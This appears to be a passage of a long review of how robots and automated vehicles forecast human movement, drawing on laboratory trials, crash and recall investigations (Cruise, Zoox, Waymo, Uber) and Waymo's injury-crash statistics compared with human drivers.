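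In interviews, eight people said they preferred the anticipating arm, and two preferred the one that waited. One of those two found it "freaky" that the robot could almost guess what they wanted. The other had seen the anticipating arm start moving in the wrong direction.

In a newer trial of body-movement forecasts, *Proactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Cooperation*, Basei, Lamon and colleagues (2026) had ten people assemble blocks for five minutes beside a robot arm that was moving objects in the same area. One version of the arm replanned around the person's current position, and the other also used a forecast of the person's movement over the next second. With the forecast, the arm completed 15.5 tasks on average instead of 12.7. It stopped to replan about three times per session instead of five, which is about half as often per task. Both versions slowed down near the person.

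The forecasts came from Graph-Mixer, the least accurate of the three methods that Falqueto and colleagues had compared on recordings, and Basei and colleagues did not train it further on their own task. So a fairly inaccurate predictor can still be useful to a planner that keeps checking the forecasts against the person's actual position. The trial is small, and Basei and colleagues call it preliminary. They also advised participants to limit their movements in front of the robot, which would have made surprises rarer than in ordinary work.

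A robot arm can keep its distance from people without forecasting their movements. *SplatCtrl* (2026) describes a pilot study in which eight people unstacked cubes beside an arm that continuously steered around them without predicting anything. The study compared this with a common industrial method in which the arm halts whenever someone enters its workspace. The reactive arm kept its distance in every trial, while the halting arm often stood idle right next to the person. That doesn't necessarily make the reactive arm safer, since a stopped arm is less likely to hurt someone than a moving one slightly further away. But the result is a reason to compare new forecasting systems with a good reactive one, as in the trial by Basei and colleagues, because outperforming an arm that just stops doesn't show that forecasts helped.

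Avoiding people can also take more time. In a trial with 18 people, Chuy, Sapra and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of moving a robot arm. One balanced several aims, one only kept away from the person, and one took the shortest path. The balanced movements took longer. Lasota and Shah found that adapting to the person saved time, so the effect seems to depend on how often the person and robot would otherwise get in each other's way.

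### Help that comes too early

A robot that hands tools to a person has to predict what they will need and when they will be ready for it. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model to do this. Such a model takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs the robot's movements, without a separate predictor. It learned from 100 demonstrations per task, in which one person did the assembly work and another steered the robot's arm by hand.

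The trained robot sometimes offered a tool before anyone had reached for it. Xu and colleagues traced this to the training data. The model outputs 16 movements at a time. In a demonstration, the moment just before the worker holds out a hand looks like waiting, but the 16 movements paired with it already include the start of the handover. The model therefore learned that a handover can begin while the worker is still busy. When a person sat still for five minutes in a test, the robot made an average of seven premature handovers. A correction that pulled the arm back towards its usual waiting positions reduced this to zero, although each version had only two runs. The correction also slowed the robot's reaction to a real request from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

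Sixteen people then assembled a toy radio with two versions of the robot. One carried out four movements, lasting about 0.3 seconds, before taking in new images. The other carried out 12, lasting about 0.8 seconds, and used the correction. The second version finished faster and had fewer failures that needed a reset, and 11 of the 16 people preferred it. But it bumped people's hands an average of 0.5 times per session, against 0.06 for the first, or about eight bumps against one. Nobody mentioned the bumps as a source of discomfort in the interviews, so a trial that measured only speed and satisfaction would not have shown that the preferred robot was clearly more dangerous in this one respect.

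People often like being helped even when it slows them down. Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people build a coloured tower from memory, alone or with a small mobile robot that fetched bricks. They were fastest alone, probably because working with the robot meant waiting for it. Yet 12 preferred the robot to help without being asked, five preferred to ask for help, and one preferred to work alone. Those who preferred to ask said they wanted more control. A hidden operator steered the robot, so the trial shows how people respond to well-timed help, but not whether software can time it well.

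Experience with robots may change these preferences. *When May I Help You?* (2026) compared a robot that offered help with one that waited. The participants included 36 people with robot experience and 20 without. Those without experience found the helpful robot more competent than the waiting one, and it made them less uncomfortable. Those with experience solved one puzzle in 247 seconds with the helpful robot, compared with 599 seconds with the waiting one, but rated the helpful robot less intelligent. By one statistical test, it also made them more uncomfortable. Only eight of the inexperienced people worked with the helpful robot, so these differences are tentative, but they suggest that results from newcomers may not hold for a workforce that uses robots daily.

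### Predictors that nobody has worked beside

Many predictors for shared workcells are never tested in a trial. Five papers already discussed, published between December 2025 and October 2026, propose or compare ways of predicting people who work beside a robot arm. Only Basei and colleagues put a person beside a working arm that acted on the forecasts. Tian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used recordings, Bulanti and colleagues used simulated reaching, and Falqueto and colleagues used recordings and some preliminary simulations. These papers are not a systematic sample, but the pattern is unsurprising, since recordings can be reused for free and a trial needs ethical approval, volunteers and a robot.

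The omission matters because papers often assume the benefit that a trial would test. Liu and colleagues write that lower prediction error can reduce unnecessary waiting and allow tighter safety margins. This is plausible, and the trial by Basei and colleagues supports the claim about waiting. But a tighter margin is safe only if the largest errors also shrink, and their model's errors were largest when people walked into the robot.

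### How people change as they get to know a robot

People's behaviour around a robot changes quickly. In *AToM* (2025), ten people who had never encountered the robot each walked 20 times through a doorway that it also had to use. One participant always went first after round five. Another went first in rounds six to eleven but gave way after round 15. The robot updated its model of each person during the trial, and it moved more efficiently once someone had settled into a habit. A predictor with a fixed model of the average person would have been wrong about one of these two for much of the trial. There were no collisions, but 200 rounds are too few to rule out a collision rate of around one in 70.

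*The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) followed newcomers through 12 episodes of work beside a robot arm. They paused often in the early episodes, then paused less and moved more often while the robot was moving. Discomfort was low by the end, though it stayed higher for people whose work area overlapped heavily with the robot's. Overlap mattered more than the robot's speed. When the arm moved in a way meant to make its goal obvious, though, newcomers paused more if it moved slowly than if it moved fast.

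Pausing less is good for output, but it also means the worker and the arm spend more time moving close to each other. The forecasts then have to be right more often, while the worker is less watchful. Recordings of newcomers contain many pauses that experienced workers no longer make, so a model trained on those recordings may predict that an experienced worker will wait when they are about to reach in. The robot itself causes this distribution shift, which can occur even if the workplace and the workers stay the same.

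Familiarity can also turn into over-trust, or relying on a robot to do more than it can. None of these trials measured over-trust directly, but some of their results suggest how it could develop. Participants in the trial by Arreghini and colleagues rated how safe they felt with the unprompted helper at 6.7 out of 7. They thought it was autonomous, but a person was watching them and steering it. People who feel as safe with a robot that really is autonomous may stop checking what it is about to do. Mild bumps that nobody minds, like those in the trial by Xu and colleagues, could also lead people to think contact is harmless, which may not be true of a heavier arm holding a sharp tool.

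People may also learn to exploit a cautious robot. If it always stops for them, they can save time by walking in front of it. Each success strengthens the habit, and the robot has to rely on its brakes more often. The people who reached around the robot in Michigan did something similar within minutes of first encountering it. Short trials show only the beginning of such habits. Participants in the 80-person trial spent about three and a half minutes with each version of the robot, far less time than a factory worker would spend with one in a first shift.

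### Evidence from real workplaces

All of these trials with robot arms were laboratory experiments. Stratton and colleagues note that warehouses generally don't let people and robots move freely in the same areas, because of concerns about safety and efficiency. That leaves few places to observe a predictive robot among ordinary staff. Kim and colleagues' soldering robot worked near staff on a motor production line, but it made no predictions.

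The field evidence comes mainly from public places. Trautman's 488 runs took place among real diners, and Huang and Mutlu describe an earlier shopping mall robot that predicted where shoppers would walk so it could approach them. These people could freely avoid the robot, unlike a nurse in a narrow corridor or a worker whose parts are on the robot's side of the bench.

The size of the benefit may also differ in real workplaces. Basei and colleagues' robot arm completed 22% more tasks with forecasts in five-minute laboratory sessions. On the motor production line, slowdowns, safety stops and ordinary waiting together added only about 8% to the time per motor, so even a perfect predictor could not have saved more than that.

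## Crash investigations and recall reports

Traffic produces situations that nobody would arrange for a trial. When one of them ends in a crash, official documents sometimes record what the machine had predicted. The United States publishes many of these documents. A company that finds a safety defect files a recall report with the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report describes the defect and the remedy. For driverless fleets, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before filing. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates selected accidents and determines their probable cause without assigning blame.

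The company writes its own recall report, so its assurances that the circumstances were rare call for some caution. An admission that the software made a wrong prediction is more credible, because the company has no obvious reason to make a false admission.

### Drivers who did something else

Cruise was a driverless car company in San Francisco. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes a crash on 3 June 2022, when one of its cars was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise car predicted that the other car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

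The police considered the other driver most at fault, and Cruise argued that it was reasonable to expect a car in a right-turn lane to turn right. But the other car's speed was evidence against a turn. Taking a bend with a 10 m radius at 40 mph would have required a sideways acceleration of $v^2/r$, or 32 m/s². That is more than three times what ordinary tyres can supply on a dry road, so the car would have had to brake hard before turning.

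Cruise stopped its cars from making such left turns and reduced the area they served. A month later it installed new software with better predictions, and it determined that this version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a similar mistake by a driverless taxi in Las Vegas. On 8 April 2025, a car edged out of a driveway towards the taxi's lane. According to Carrier Management (2025), the taxi's software predicted that the car would keep going, so the taxi slowed down and steered right. The car stopped to let the taxi pass, and the taxi braked hard but too late to avoid hitting it. The taxi was empty and nobody was hurt.

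Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull out. Drivers who edge out of driveways often do pull out, so the confidence matters as much as the prediction. Since a collision does far more harm than a needless stop, the planner should have prepared for the other car to stop even if the predictor gave that only a 1% probability. Zoox did not publish the predicted probability, so it is unclear whether the predictor was overconfident or the planner failed to account for the less likely outcome. A contingency planner, like the one that reduced crashes in the nuPlan simulations, would have kept a plan for both cases.

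Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. Two days after the crash, it resumed driverless service on slower roads while it worked on the software. This narrowed the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds a system is designed for. Within nine days of the crash, all 270 affected vehicles had new software.

### Vehicles that move in unusual ways

A different kind of prediction error led a Cruise car to run into the back of a San Francisco bus in March 2023. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. When the bus began to slow down, the software still predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the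 rear section would follow. The car therefore began braking too late, although the rear section was in view.

It was sensible for the software to remember the half of the bus that had gone out of sight and to assume that both halves moved together, but it should not have given its guess about the hidden half more weight than sensor observations of the visible half. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release ten weeks before the crash, and updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after it. A new release can create a prediction error that the old one did not have, so tests on an earlier version don't establish whether the current one is safe.

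In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car travelling in that lane hit it from behind. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion but does not describe the predicted path. Most vehicles go roughly where their wheels point, and a predictor that relied on this would mispredict the path of a pickup on a tow hook. Waymo updated its 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

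The second collision points to a risk specific to fleets. Two cars with the same software are likely to misjudge an odd vehicle in the same way, and a whole fleet can keep making that mistake until the company intervenes. Two human drivers would probably judge the vehicle differently, so one driver's mistake is only weak evidence of what the next will do.

### Braking for a collision that was not coming

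Zoox's other prediction recall of 2025 involved the opposite error. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two of its test vehicles, both with safety drivers. In the Las Vegas crash, the vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it just as a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Claims Journal (2025) describes the general fault as an overcautious reaction to a cyclist in or near a crossing when the vehicle's light had just turned green.

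In the San Francisco case, according to the chronology Zoox filed, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the vehicle and moved across from its left side to its right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked hard, which helped cause the motorcycle to hit the vehicle.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and motorcyclists, and three people were injured. Nobody was injured as a result of the wrong forecasts about the pickup in Phoenix and the car in the Las Vegas driveway. The harm a needless stop can do depends on who is behind the vehicle, which a forecast of the people in front doesn't take into account.

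Zoox updated its fleet's software in July and November 2024. It told NHTSA in several meetings that neither fault was a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm was slight. It filed the recall in March 2025 in light of NHTSA's position. NHTSA then closed its investigation, partly because Zoox's data showed that the new software had resolved the problem.

### How Uber's test car lost track of a pedestrian

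On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software predicted as the car approached her at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
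|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

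The software forecast each object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its type, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. The radar and laser scanner had detected the woman from over 100 m away, but the software kept discarding the positions that showed she was walking across the road.

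An unbroken track of her movement would probably have been enough to forecast her path, since even the constant velocity model should have placed her in the car's lane. With a response time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the car could still have stopped if it had begun to respond about two seconds before impact. The system therefore had about 3.6 seconds after first detecting her to forecast her path correctly.

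Even if Uber's software had classified the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The software did not predict that the woman would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The operator was looking down towards a phone. The car struck the woman at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of the correct prediction would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

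The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The wrong forecasts were therefore one of several failures.

Afterwards, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also removed the braking delay and switched the factory system back on. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. The simulation is good evidence that the changes fixed this fault, but much weaker evidence that the software would handle other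 unusual pedestrians, because Uber's engineers knew exactly which case they had to fix.

### People the car cannot see yet

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. She had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which says the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo gave a similar account.

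The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) corrects this using video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the SUV in front. The difference matters because children are likely to get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time. The NTSB published these preliminary findings in March and appears not to have issued a final report by early December 2026.

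Waymo says that its car detected the girl as soon as she came out from behind the SUV, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026). Waymo also says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). If that account is right, motion prediction could have done little, because it needs a detected person whose movement it can extend, and only caution before she appeared could have prevented the collision.

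Waymo's figures show that driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the crash. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance than stopping from 15 mph at the same braking rate. The slower car also travels less far before its brakes act. So if the girl had appeared at the same distance in front of a car doing 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 12 m beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, so obeying the speed limit did not by itself ensure that the car could stop.

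The same reasoning gives a rough speed limit for passing any obstruction. Suppose a hidden person comes into view at a sideways distance $s$ from the car's path and moves towards it at speed $u$. They reach the path after a time $s/u$. A car that is far enough away can stop, and the front of a very close one will already have passed. Between the two lies a stretch in which the car can do neither. With response time $t_r$ and braking rate $a$, that stretch disappears when the stopping distance is no longer than the distance the car covers in the time $s/u$:

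$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le \frac{v\,s}{u}, \quad\text{so}\quad v\le 2a\left(\frac{s}{u}-t_r\right).$$

The table assumes a half-second response and braking at 7 m/s².

| Sideways distance | Person walking at 1.4 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 18 mph | No safe speed |
| 2 m | 29 mph | 5 mph |
| 3 m | 51 mph | 16 mph |

These limits are slightly generous, since a person can also run into the side of a passing car. They show that leaving more room helps a lot, and that a running child is much harder to handle than a walking adult. A car can't prepare for the worst everywhere, because at these limits, if it assumed that a child might run out from behind every parked vehicle, it would crawl along most city streets, much like the freezing robot in a crowd.

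The car therefore has to estimate the chance that somebody is hidden there. This is still a prediction of human behaviour, but about a place and a time of day instead of a person the car is tracking. The clues in Santa Monica were strong. NHTSA lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, and is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at that hour.

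### People the machine assumes are not there

Industrial accidents are harder to analyse in this way. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues noted in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (2019) that the United States had no standard code for robot-related injuries and that its injury records gave little detail about how the injuries happened. Of the accidents they describe, the closest to a prediction failure involved a driverless forklift in Washington State.

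Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* describes a laser-guided forklift that stopped and sounded an alarm if its sensors detected something in its path. The alarm continued until a worker removed the obstacle. In December 2015, a 45-year-old man went to clear what was probably a piece of plastic stuck to the forks. He didn't press the emergency stop, although the manufacturer required it. Investigators think he was bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area the sensors covered. Once the obstruction was gone, the forklift started again and the forks came down on him.

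The account gives no sign that the forklift predicted anyone's movements. It was designed on the fixed assumption that nobody was in danger once the sensors' path was clear. But the alarm called a worker to the machine, so someone was especially likely to be nearby just after an obstacle disappeared. The investigators recommended better training and stricter procedures. Safety would depend less on everyone following the rules if the forklift stayed still until the worker confirmed that they had stepped away.

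A Zoox taxi made a comparable mistake in San Francisco in May 2025. A person on an electric scooter hit the stationary taxi and fell beside it. The taxi then began to move, but did not touch the person. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could stop detecting someone lying next to the vehicle and set off again. A memory that a person had been there a moment earlier, and had not been seen to leave, would have been a better guide than the latest sensor reading.

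People also make wrong predictions about machines. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute, describes a man who got past a safety rail and died when the back of a robot pinned him against a steel pole. He apparently thought the space behind the robot was safe. The only safeguard was at the gate, so the system's designers had in effect assumed that people would enter there.

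At an Australian mine, the driver of a water cart did not know that a driverless truck was about to turn across the cart's route. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* found that the turning loop existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time after it detected the cart. The driver had minor injuries. A sign at the turning loop would have helped, and better prediction by the truck might have helped too.

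### Sorting the failures

Avride's August 2026 recall is hard to classify. Avride runs automated cars in Texas with an operator in the driver's seat. When NHTSA opened an investigation in May, its *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) listed 16 crashes and one alleged minor injury. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects.

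Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) covers only the sideways manoeuvres, which it attributes to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", and does not mention prediction. A car might move into an occupied lane because it failed to detect the other vehicle, wrongly predicted where that vehicle would go, or accepted too small a gap. The remedy restricted when the 223 cars could change lanes, which could reduce crashes from any of these causes. The stationary objects, at least, can't have been hard to forecast. Some recalls clearly do not involve forecasting, such as Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which concerns heavy smoke that the software might not detect.

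The table sorts the cases by what went wrong and considers whether an ordinary prediction benchmark could have revealed the problem.

| Failure | Cases | Could a benchmark reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong about a driver's next move | Cruise 2022, Zoox driveway | Yes, with enough similar scenes and a score for the probabilities |
| Wrong about how a vehicle moves | Cruise bus, Waymo pickup | Only if the recordings include such vehicles |
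| Discarded a person's earlier movements | Uber | Not if the benchmark supplies complete tracks |
| Predicted a conflict that did not exist | Zoox braking | Partly, but not the effect on traffic behind |
| Person not yet visible | Waymo, Santa Monica | No |
| Person lost or outside the sensors' view | Forklift, Zoox scooter | No |
| Person misjudged the machine | Water cart, 1984 robot | No |
| Cause unclear | Avride | Unknown |

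A company whose predictor tops a leaderboard could therefore still be exposed to most of these failures. Several arise from how the predictor interacts with another part of the machine, such as the tracker that supplies a person's earlier positions or the planner that decides how much uncertainty to allow for, so testing the predictor alone would miss them.

### How often such failures happen

The number of cases in each row is a poor guide to how common each failure is. Among these reports, only Cruise's filing on the left turn gives a number of attempts, with one such crash in 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. Because that rate rests on a single crash, its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 22,000 to one in 4.9 million. The rate that matters most is how often a turn ends in a crash when another car is speeding in the wrong lane. Very few of the turns can have involved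 such a car, and Cruise does not say how the software handled the others that did.

Reports also depend on what investigators and companies choose to examine. A list of probable causes would attribute the Tempe crash to operator distraction and omit that the software had repeatedly predicted the wrong path. Companies mostly do not disclose near misses. Avride says that it reviewed its near misses and the occasions when operators took over, but its recall report gives no figures for either. A filed remedy also does not prove that the problem has been fixed. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator began checking whether an earlier Waymo software recall had worked.

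The largest gap in these records is the crashes that correct predictions prevented. If a car predicts that a cyclist will swerve and slows down in time, nobody investigates. Suppose one fleet meets 1,000 situations in which a wrong prediction would cause a crash and predicts 998 correctly, while another meets ten and predicts eight correctly. Both fleets report two crashes, although the first fleet's predictions fail in one of every 500 such situations and the second's in one of every five.

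## Injury and crash statistics from machines in service

Crash reports leave out the situations that a machine handled well. Dividing a fleet's crashes by the miles it drove accounts for them, because the total includes miles on which the cars passed pedestrians safely. The resulting rate shows how often people got hurt, though not how often a forecast was wrong. In the United States, companies have to report automated vehicles' crashes to NHTSA, but not their mileage. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so the best available crash rates are for its cars.

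### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had about 183 crashes that injured someone, inside or outside the car. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 such crashes over the same distance in the same places, so its cars had 82% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

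| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |
| Two vehicles at a junction | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |

The pedestrian and cyclist figures are the strongest evidence so far that a machine in ordinary service can operate safely around people. The crash counts are small, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. Allowing for chance variation in Waymo's counts, the reduction is about 84% to 97% for pedestrians and 74% to 94% for cyclists. These ranges treat the figures for human drivers as exact, although those figures are estimates.

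### How Waymo estimates the human figures

Waymo estimates the crash rate of human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It divides the number of vehicles in crashes, rather than the number of crashes, by the miles driven. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo's own count has one entry for each of its cars in a crash, so the human figure has to count cars too.

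Two adjustments then raise the human crash rate. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. It also assumes, from a national estimate, that police aren't told about 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. Without this second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't apply it to airbag or serious-injury crashes.

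### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, studied the crash reports that all companies filed from July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and other unsuitable cases, which left 736 crashes. Many of these were too minor for a human driver to report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They ignored the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side.

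They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes (22%). Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. The researchers compared these 64 crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, and did not adjust for crashes that people fail to report.

| Area | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference | Waymo crashes |
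|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | 31 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | 6 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | 25 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | 2 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | 64 |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the Austin difference as 4%, but two crashes are too few to make either figure reliable. The true rate there could be anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

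The smaller reduction in San Francisco may be due more to the police records than to Waymo's driving. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that reporting is inconsistent, and the data support this. Injuries occurred in 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco and 29% of those in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco go unrecorded. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

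Teoh and colleagues still put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco far below Waymo's estimate, at 1.27 per million miles compared with 6.71. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would be about 4.56, which would close about 40% of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted the figures towards the streets its cars use.

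This matters most for pedestrians and cyclists. At the rates that Teoh and colleagues found across all four areas, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes and 14 cyclist crashes in 271 million miles, instead of the 93 and 65 that Waymo estimates. Waymo's 7 pedestrian crashes would still be clearly fewer, but its 9 cyclist crashes might not be clearly fewer than 14. The lower estimates are probably unfair to Waymo, since a taxi service spends more time than most drivers in places with many pedestrians and cyclists, but they show that the cyclist result depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues' own counts, one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, are too small to resolve this.

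### Objections and replies

Crashes involving driverless cars may injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had no passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect using crash reports from all US operators. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

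That difference suggests, very roughly, that Waymo's cars might have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183 if they had always carried passengers, still 72% fewer than expected. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82%. An empty car can still injure a pedestrian, so this objection hardly affects the figures most relevant to predicting human behaviour.

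Critics also say that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring how its service changes road safety today. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a harder standard, human drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, though this group still includes some drunk drivers. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than that group.

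The companies write the crash reports themselves, which could bias the descriptions. Jang used a language model to judge from the reports which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model classified only seven of these correctly. Jang concluded that the model's judgements reflected the companies' way of describing events, and used the contact points instead. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but Teoh and colleagues also relied on the descriptions. Injuries and airbag deployments are harder to misrepresent, so those totals are more trustworthy than judgements about which vehicle struck the other.

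Both comparisons leave out freeways, so they don't cover faults that occur there. In a 2026 recall notice, for example, NHTSA warned that Waymo cars might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

### What the totals show about prediction

The totals show that the whole system, from sensors to brakes, works well where Waymo operates, but not how much its predictions of human behaviour contribute. Injury crashes involving a single vehicle fell by 97%, slightly more than pedestrian crashes, and in many single-vehicle crashes a driver runs off the road with nobody else nearby to predict. Because an automated system is never drunk, tired or distracted, it should have fewer crashes of every kind, even if its predictions are mediocre.

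The totals put an upper limit on the harm that prediction errors could be causing. If the cars often failed to predict that pedestrians would step out, and nothing else compensated, so few as seven injury crashes in 271 million miles would be very unlikely. Cautious speeds may be compensating for some wrong forecasts, but the pedestrian avoids injury either way.

Rear-end crashes are a partial measure of the opposite error, braking for something that doesn't happen. They account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and have fallen less than other types. In Teoh and colleagues' two-vehicle cases, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car 13 times and the Waymo car ran into another vehicle twice. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, though the difference is not quite statistically significant. Needless braking may have caused some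 of these crashes, but it has not made Waymo cars more likely than human-driven ones to be hit from behind.

These results may not apply to other companies. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged reportable, but they could not calculate a rate without its mileage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the tests differed from ordinary driving and Autoware is not a commercial taxi service. But a regulator would be wrong to approve one driving system because another had done well.

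There is better evidence that Waymo's own results carry over to new cities. Its injury crash rate was between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, including Atlanta, where it had driven only 8.6 million miles. However, none of these areas gets much snow. The results suggest that Waymo would perform well in a similar American city, but they are weak evidence that it would do so in Oslo or Delhi, where the weather or the way people cross the road may be very different.

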